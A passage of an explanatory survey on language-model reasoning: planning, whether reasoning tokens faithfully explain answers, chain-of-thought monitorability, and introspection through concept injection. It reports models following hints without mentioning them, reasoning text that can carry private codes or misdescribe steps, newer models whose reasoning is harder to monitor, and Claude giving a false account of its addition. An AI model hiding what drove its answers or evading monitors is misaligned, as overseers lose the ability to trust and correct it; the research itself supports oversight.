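The comparison with the drinks machines is also limited because S makes a hidden random choice, whereas an ordinary language model's random choices all appear in the text. For the couplet about the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the first line already determined the ending under either method. Planning must therefore involve more than an ending fixed in advance.

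*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a suitable definition of planning, in which a model plans only if some representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". The paper finds that, by this standard, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

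Other studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding a suitable vector altered planning in 23 open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. But when they replaced activations with those from another run, only the largest Gemma model, Gemma-3-27B, turned out to rely on this information. The different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Adding a vector shows that researchers can push a model towards an ending, but it doesn't show that the model normally gets there in the same way. A probe could also find the rhyme at the line break in two models that both end the couplet with "rabbit", even if only one of them used it to write the line.

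## Reasoning tokens as log, state and explanation

Reasoning tokens often read like an account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes "4 boxes of 3 pens make 12 pens" and then answers "12". A reader could treat the sentence about pens as a log, which records the steps of the computation as they occurred, or as an explanation, which is faithful if it correctly describes how the model got to 12. The reader could also treat it only as state, which the model goes on to use, without assuming that it describes anything.

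Reasoning tokens are always part of the token state because they are part of the context. Whether they are also a log or a faithful explanation depends on the model and the task, though many researchers assume they are. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that, of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning tokens, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

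### A whiteboard and a list of numbers

Levy and colleagues compare generation to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory goes back to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They may do several sums in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that nobody else would understand. Someone who reads the board afterwards could misinterpret it even if the person needed every word. (The analogy leaves out the KV cache.)

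Their other example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and turn up in many counting problems. Each number after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones. For the sixth, the sum is

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

If a program adds one number at a time to a list, and at each step receives only the list so far, the list is the program's state. Levy and colleagues use this example to illustrate two misconceptions about reasoning tokens.

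One is that the text is complete. The program used 14 to compute 42, but the list shows none of the multiplications. A program that computed two numbers per step and wrote only the second would write just 1, 5, 42. As with the three programs for sums, the output also doesn't determine the method. A program could compute each Catalan number from the previous one alone, getting 42 as 14 × 18 ÷ 6, and write the same list.

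The text may also represent something different in the model's computation from what a reader takes it to mean. Suppose a program that computes Catalan numbers adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from 52 and correctly reports 42. This list stores the program's state as well as the unshifted numbers would, but a reader who took 24 for the fifth Catalan number would be wrong.

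These examples show that a text can be useful to the system that wrote it and still mislead a reader. The examples don't show how often this happens in language models, although Levy and colleagues state as a general finding that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues also mention a reason to expect the opposite. Training on human language may lead models to use words in their ordinary senses, since an elaborate code would take extra computation.

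### Searching the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every step, because ordinary prose is hard to check for hidden meanings. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each path in the training data followed a log of the search that had found it.

The search used a standard algorithm called A* ("A star"). It keeps a list of squares to explore and gives each one a score:

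f = g + h

A square's score is g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A square 6 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has a score of 13. The algorithm repeatedly takes the square with the lowest score, closes it and adds its free neighbours to the list. The log records each square that the algorithm adds or closes, with its values of g and h.

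Other models were trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with the search log from a different maze. A program then replayed the searches that each model wrote for new mazes and checked them for mistakes, such as a step into a wall.

| Search in the training data | Mazes without loops: correct paths | Valid searches among these | Mazes with random walls: correct paths | Valid searches among these |
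|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| For the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| For a different maze | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant searches never wrote a valid search, yet they found at least as many paths as the models trained on correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped logs in a smaller training set. Accuracy was high when all the logs were correct or all were swapped, and lower when the two were mixed. They conclude that consistent training text matters more for accuracy than correct text.

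They also argue that a valid search reliably predicts a correct path only if every correct path comes with a valid search, which is a stricter standard than evidence has to meet. Under the checker's rules, a valid search always comes with a correct path, because a mismatch between the two counts as a mistake. For the model trained on correct searches, the search is very informative about the answer. In 1,000 mazes without loops, this model would write about 781 correct paths with a valid search, 18 correct paths with an invalid one, and 201 wrong paths. About 80% of all its paths would be correct, compared with 18 of the 219 that come with an invalid search, or about 8%.

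Further training can weaken this connection. Valmeekam and colleagues continued to train their models with rewards for correct paths only, much as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The model for mazes with random walls went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, but the share of these with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. By the same calculation, a path that followed an invalid search was correct about 20% of the time before this training and about 82% afterwards, so an invalid search had become a poor sign of an incorrect path. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the share of correct paths with a valid search did not fall.

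The length of the search was also a poor guide to the difficulty of a maze. When tested on mazes without loops, the model trained on them wrote longer searches for the ones that were harder for A* (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). On mazes with random walls, the same model's correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group ran these experiments, also describe a simpler test in which the start and the goal lay in open space. A* would need very little work to solve it, but a model trained on complex mazes failed and often kept writing until it ran out of context.

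### Dots that help

Surprisingly, a search through the wrong maze still helps. One possible reason is that extra tokens, whatever they are, give the network more positions at which to compute.

Suppose a model is asked whether any two of ten given numbers add up to 100. There are 45 pairs. If the model wrote 45 dots before its answer, it could in principle check one pair at each dot's position, then use attention at the answer's position to find whether any pair added up to 100. A reader could learn nothing about this work from the dots.

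Researchers call such text filler tokens. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman studied them in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Levy and colleagues cite that paper for the point that each token slightly increases the available computation, by the same amount whatever the token is. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite it for one of three ways reasoning text can be unfaithful. In this one, the model needs the computation done while it writes, but the words don't reflect that computation. In the other two, the model justifies an answer that is already settled or hides information in its choice of words.

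The maze experiments don't establish that the swapped searches worked as filler. Even irrelevant searches may have taught the models during training how squares and coordinates relate. The path is also a long string of moves, each of which can build on the ones before it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating reasoning tokens as additions to the prompt that a model has learned to write because they make a correct answer more likely, whether or not anyone can understand them.

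### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can add something to a prompt that may influence a large commercial model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it, even though no program can replay reasoning written in prose. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but none of the reasoning mentioned it.

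Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If a model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it. They found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Reasoning models may still acknowledge hints more often than other models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier comparison found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but that comparison used only one type of hint.

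The Redwood Research post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a rerun of Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models, including several from 2026. Every model still followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints any more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, switched to a wrong option 24% of the time when a black square had marked the answer in ten earlier examples.

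All 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of the difference arose because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had previously got wrong, and a model sometimes solves such a question on a second try without help. When they removed questions that the model could sometimes solve alone, the median difference fell to 19 points.

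The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. However, OpenAI shows only summaries of the models' reasoning, and these may have left out mentions of the hints.

The rates also depend on which model judges the texts. In the rerun, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it seemed far more faithful. When Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judged the same texts instead of Claude Opus 4.8, R1's faithfulness score was close to the one Chen and colleagues had reported. Without an independent standard, nobody can tell which judge is right.

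Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint studies wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful, since any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other tests. The hint also appeared much more often when the models had a larger budget for generating text.

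The distinction is sound, and the list of Catalan numbers illustrates it: the list omits every multiplication but contains no false number. But leaving out a hint that decided the answer is more serious than leaving out a multiplication. If a model picks B because of the professor and then gives a textbook argument for B, the reader is misled about why the model picked it. The argument may also persuade the reader that B is correct. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answers.

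### What a long computation has to write down

Following a professor's hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it within a single forward pass. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps in an ordinary model has to pass through the reasoning tokens at some point.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a problem takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. After 32 steps, the computation has reached the top layer, and the model can only bring the result back to the bottom layer by writing a token. It has to do this at least three times to finish the problem.

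A fixed row of dots would not help here, because it adds positions where the network can work in parallel but carries no results back to the first layer.

The argument shows that some intermediate result must affect the tokens, but not that a reader could recognise it. The tokens could carry the result in a private code, like the Catalan numbers with 10 added. The result could also fit in very few tokens, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can distinguish 100,000 possible results. Most of a long text could then be irrelevant.

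A problem that takes people many steps does not always require many layers. The models that followed 100 shuffles needed only about seven layers because they combined many pairs of shuffles at once. The argument applies only when no such shortcut exists or the model has not learned one.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, examines whether reasoning text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, rather than whether it contains everything that influenced the answer. The researchers gave models questions that the models could not feasibly answer without a clue. When a model needed reasoning tokens to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use, according to METR's progress report for June to August 2025.

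This fits the hint studies. When a clue takes a lot of work to use, the model writes out some of that work, but it can use an answer letter supplied by a professor without writing anything about it. METR suggests thinking of reasoning tokens more as a tool for memory and planning than as a story about the model's reasoning. The monitor's success shows that the text was informative about whether the model had used the clue, but the text could still have misdescribed or omitted many of the steps.

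### Which sentences change the answer

Researchers can also measure how much individual sentences matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, written by a smaller, 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they cut the text just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They also let it continue 100 times with the sentence in place, and compared the final answers. Because the model often writes the same thing again, they counted only those runs without the original sentence in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning. The importance of a sentence is

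Σ p(answer without the sentence) × log [p(answer without) ÷ p(answer with)]

summed over all the answers. This is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Hexadecimal numbers use base 16, and each digit corresponds to up to four binary ones, so the model began by pursuing the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Suppose the model answered 19 in 80% of runs with a certain sentence and in 30% of runs without it, and otherwise answered 20. The importance of the sentence would be

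0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.8) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = 0.84 bits

Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that go back on an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that carry out calculations. When the researchers used a simpler method, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. The difference makes sense if a calculation follows from an earlier plan. Removing the calculation changes little because the model will probably redo it, whereas a different plan can lead to a different calculation.

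If a researcher removes a sentence from a model's reasoning, its content often reappears later in the solution, so the sentence seems less important than the idea it expresses. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore also measures what happens when the idea is missing from the entire text.

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that state plans, express uncertainty or check results. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen heads. The researchers then blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the correlation was weak (0.20 on average).

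These results are good evidence that the model uses its reasoning tokens as state. They are weaker evidence about what the sentences represent in the model's computation, since the same method would also find that changing 12 to 13 matters in the list with 10 added. But the categories, such as "plan" and "calculation", are based on the sentences' ordinary meaning. If sentences that read as plans also tend to influence what follows, their ordinary meaning is at least a rough guide to their function. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exempt this kind of research from their criticism, which concerns what users can read into the text.

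The results also bear on how to read "wait" and "aha" in a reasoning trace. They are consistent with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that changes of approach seldom raised accuracy, because a sentence that reverses an earlier step can strongly affect the answer without improving it.

### How much a reader can learn

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define what a reader can learn with the same notion of mutual information that researchers apply to probes. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning tokens, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program works in general or only on the tests that the model has seen. Then

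I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that reasoning carries about an output consists of information about the property the reader cares about and information about everything else in the output. Suppose the reader wants to know whether a program is general or specific to the tests. For a given prompt, the model writes four programs equally often, one for each combination of general or test-specific code and tabs or spaces. If the reasoning reveals only the indentation, it carries 1 bit about the output but 0 bits about whether the program is general.

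Now suppose the reasoning correctly indicates in 90% of cases whether the program is general. It then carries 0.53 bits about this property, and the best possible monitor improves from 50% accuracy to 90%. Anwar and colleagues prove that this improvement, δ, is limited by

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in natural units. Since 0.53 bits is 0.37 natural units, the limit here is 0.86, well above the actual improvement of 0.40. The limit is most useful when the information is close to zero, because then no monitor can gain much from the text.

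A real monitor can do worse than the best possible one in two ways. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output, like a reader who doesn't know that the program added 10 to each number. Or it may be unable to judge the output even when it has the exact output.

None of this requires the text to be faithful. Anwar and colleagues note that reasoning can carry information about an output simply because it quotes the output or justifies it after the fact. Conversely, a faithful text might describe only steps that are the same in every run, and so not help distinguish one output from another. Their framework also concerns properties of the output, so a text could be very informative about what a model will do without showing which internal process led to it.

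### Evidence for one is not evidence for the other

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) presents two case studies in which a monitor's success does not match the evidence about the internal process.

In one study, a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 looked for security flaws in programs. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing the component along this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the model used what its text described. However, a probe of the activations did no better than a classifier that read only the text.

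Three other language models then judged whether the analyses were correct. They saw the program, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their joint verdict was right 42% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every analysis "correct". In one case, they accepted a detailed explanation of a memory error that could not occur. Human experts with the same material agreed with one another moderately well, so the judges' failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

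The other study used hints from an authority. The model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 112 of 398 questions. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test, but it also had access to the correct answers, and a rule using only the final answer would have done equally well, so the result provided no evidence about the reasoning text. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the model failed. In a selected set of cases, 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the authority, but this doesn't establish that the hint worked the way they described.

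Li and colleagues propose that researchers list each link between computation, text, output and monitor, and say whether they tested or assumed it. For the study of authority hints, they conclude that one could use the monitor to flag similar cases, but should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### From mazes to frontier models

The maze models are very different from commercial ones. They have about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were trained only on mazes. The researchers also deliberately trained some of them to write irrelevant searches, which a company would not do. A frontier model is first trained on human text, in which "therefore" usually introduces a consequence. This is a reason to expect it to use words in the ordinary way, and it doesn't apply to a maze model.

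Some of the results extend to larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they took a model already trained on ordinary text, Qwen3 8B, and trained it on the same mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments with Llama and Qwen models on questions whose intermediate steps a program could check. The models often gave correct answers after incorrect steps, and training on incorrect steps produced better answers than training on correct ones.

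These experiments are strong evidence against the common inference that a correct answer came from correct reasoning. They also show that rewarding only the answer can make the reasoning text less valid even as the answers improve. They are much weaker evidence of how often a frontier model's reasoning text misleads readers, because that depends on what the model's training rewarded and how far the text has moved from ordinary language.

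Companies have begun to report on this, and several reports from 2026 are unfavourable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model acknowledges that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI has not seen evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. They also report that Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less in more powerful models.

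Davies and Bearman cite research that found some reasoning models use words in ways that are unnatural to human readers. When OpenAI published examples of reasoning by misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations". The need for these suggests that some words in the reasoning no longer mean what a reader would expect, and a reader who relies on the interpretations has to trust whoever wrote them.

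Frontier models can also do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates how long a task takes a person if Astra has a 50% chance of completing it without reasoning tokens. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, describe Astra as a "looped transformer", which runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If 32 layers ran four times for each token, the model could carry out 128 dependent steps in one forward pass, and it would no longer have to write down any intermediate results for the 100-step problem.

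## A model's statements about its own processing

When a model shows no working, a user can still ask it how it reached its answer. The researchers who found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

The researchers also traced the computation that led to 95 and found no carrying step. One path used approximate sizes to estimate a total near 92. A parallel path used a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

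Training adjusted Claude's weights until it got sums right, by whatever method worked. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people write, which describe carrying the 1. The explanation it gave is false, and it is also useless as a trace of the method, because Claude would presumably have given the same one if it had found 95 in a lookup table.

A statement can also be true without being a trace. Models often say that they are transformers, networks that alternate attention with feedforward layers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that a model can say this correctly because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. A network with a very different design would say the same thing after the same training.

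### Definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the least demanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

In their negative example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote six lines about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model cannot read aloud, so it was most plausibly imitating how people describe their writing.

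Their positive example is temperature, the setting that controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. When the temperature was set low, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated that it was "relatively low" because its answers had been consistent and unsurprising. The temperature was causally linked to the estimate, because it had affected the tokens on which the model based that estimate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever, and a causal process links the fever to the statement, but they know about the fever only from reading the thermometer, which anyone else in the room could have done.

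Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people can only infer from your face, your words or a medical test. Song and colleagues build privileged access into their definition of introspection. A process qualifies only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

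They then tested four newer models on temperature. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentence, and no better than chance.

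A model could in principle have an advantage here, because it might detect that the program had drawn many tokens to which the model assigned low probability. An outsider without the model's probabilities could not check this directly. The results suggest that these models did not use this advantage.

Lindsey's definition has four criteria, and each of them excludes a different kind of statement:

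| Criterion | Requirement | A statement that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct. | "I carried the 1." |
| Grounding | If the state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. | "I am a transformer." |
| Internality | The state affects the description without going through text the model has already written. | "My temperature is low," judged from its own sentences. |
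| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state internally before or while describing it. | "I am thinking about love," when a push towards the word "love" is the only cause. |

A model's description of its own processing is grounded only if it changes to match changes in that processing. This is a stricter requirement than being a trace, which only has to vary with the process in some way.

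A model's statement can be correct and depend on its internal state without meeting the fourth criterion. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins in the usual way, with "I am thinking about", and the push then supplies "love". The model need not have recognised anything before the word came out. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought, since a push towards "love" doesn't directly produce the answer "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

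### Causal bypassing

To test whether a model's report is grounded in an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes too. They hope to find that the intervention changes the state, which in turn changes the report. But the intervention may instead affect the report directly. The report would then be accurate, and would change whenever the researchers intervened, without depending on the state. This problem is known as causal bypassing.

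Suppose a car's fuel gauge is stuck, so a mechanic fills the tank and pushes the needle to "full" by hand. The needle is now correct, and it moved when the mechanic filled the tank, but it will still point to "full" when the tank is empty.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. They may have detected their own tendency, or the training could have taught them to take risks and, separately, to describe themselves as people who take risks do. Hints in a prompt raise a similar problem, because a model can mention a hint it has read whether or not the hint influenced its answer.

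### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment tries to avoid this problem. The researchers told a model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

The researchers made a vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept.

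Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, the standard Claude models never reported an injected thought. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would produce no false alarms only about 5% of the time. A correct report was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence that there had been none, because Claude missed most of the injections.

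In some failures, the concept affected the text even though Claude denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", Claude answered that it detected no injected thought and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept took over, and an injection of "dust" led Claude to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. Even in the successes, only the detection and the concept are verified, so Claude might have made up other details, such as a thought being "overly intense".

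In another experiment, researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When they also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both conditions, so only the earlier activations, still available through the cache, could explain the difference.

### Could injection bypass the state too?

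A model could say "yes" when asked about an injection without having detected anything. An injected "all caps" vector is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it seems unlikely to cause a "yes" directly. But the vector might make the model more likely to mention all caps, and after a "yes" the answer can go on to mention it.

Lindsey tested the desire-to-mention explanation by changing the instructions so that the model would talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude could then bring up the injected concept after either answer, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a stronger test on two open models, in which the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms. This makes it unlikely that a desire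 to mention the concept fully explains the detections.

A simpler worry is that injections make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and Claude did not say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a shift. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes", relative to "no", by 3. If the difference starts at −8, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, which would be hard to notice in 100 trials. If it starts at −2, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 73%. An unrelated question, such as whether the Earth is flat, may start at a very different point from a question about injected thoughts.

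*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found that such a general shift accounts for part of the effect. Its own task avoids yes-or-no questions. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a vector at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label or answer "none", and the researchers use only its scores for the first token of the answer. The text is always the same, so it doesn't reveal the correct answer.

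Three fairly small models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% by guessing. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. Random vectors of the same size did not produce this success. The figures overstate how well the models would do on arbitrary concepts, since the experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round. They are still strong evidence that the results don't come from a general push towards "yes", because such a push could not help a model locate the injection.

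### That something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's detection rate varied between 3.6% and 53.9% depending on the layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was tested in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

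Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were ordinary, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. A correct guess comes mostly from the injected vector, which keeps pushing the model towards the word.

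The statement "I detect a thought about apples" therefore provides evidence of an injection but hardly any evidence that the injected concept was apples. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an influential theory in psychology that people notice something has happened in their minds and then make up the details.

The controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it still said "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any control question, so some of the effect survives. But a single "yes" is weaker evidence than the lack of false alarms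 without an injection suggests.

### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injected vectors in Google's Gemma 3 27B to two groups of components. "Gate" components produce the default answer "no". Earlier components respond to the injected vectors and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early components, but these components act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

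The study also tested whether some vectors point in a "yes" direction. If one direction in the activations controlled the answer, the vector from concept A to concept B and its opposite could not both push the model towards "yes". Both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. So something in the model responds to how far the activations are from normal, in either direction.

The ability to detect an injection depends on training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. The developers of another model, OLMo, published versions from each stage of training. Its reports first differed between trials with and without an injection after preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers over the other. Training on examples of good answers alone did not produce this difference.

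A model's willingness to report is separate from its ability to detect. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Assistants learn to deny that they have thoughts or feelings, and that habit seems to suppress correct reports too. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore uses methods from psychology that compare correct detections with false alarms instead of counting how often a model answers "yes".

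Zou and colleagues found a similar division between attention heads. One group influences whether a model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer help choose which. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from one run with the later heads' outputs from another run, in which the injection was at a different position, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. Switching off the first group suppressed the report even when information about the position was still available.

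### A signal that does not reach the answer

In experiments that continue the injection while the model answers, the vector can directly affect the words of the answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this effect in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an earlier exchange, whose wording was fixed, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. Any evidence of the injection had to come from the KV cache.

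When the prompt was a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. A second prompt added a document that explained how information could pass through the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. A "yes" would multiply the odds of an injection by only 1.5 with the first prompt but by about 50 with the second.

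They also measured how much information the model's answers gave about the injected concept. On each trial they injected one of nine concepts, such as "death" or "bread", and the model chose from a numbered list. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The model's choices gave 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a third of the maximum. Gaining 1.05 bits leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among 2^(3.17 − 1.05) ≈ 4.3 equally likely concepts. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits.

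Accuracy varied widely around that average. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these choices from the network's inner layers because the signal peaked shortly before the end and weakened in the last few layers, so the model's answers alone would have revealed less.

These results seem to conflict with the claim that models detect an injection without knowing its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the cache can keep biasing the model towards a concept after the injection stops, so a higher probability for "death" on the list need not mean that the model has recognised anything. This explanation is hard to rule out because the measure depends on which concept becomes more probable. But in both studies, detection is easier to show than knowledge of the content.

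The document's effect is also hard to interpret. On Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. On the Qwen model, injections also changed answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the change may therefore come from the model's uncertainty about the question.

### Asking for a number

Companies and researchers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state, for example to assess its welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes covered four states: happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning. After each turn of a conversation, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then continued the conversation as if they had never asked.

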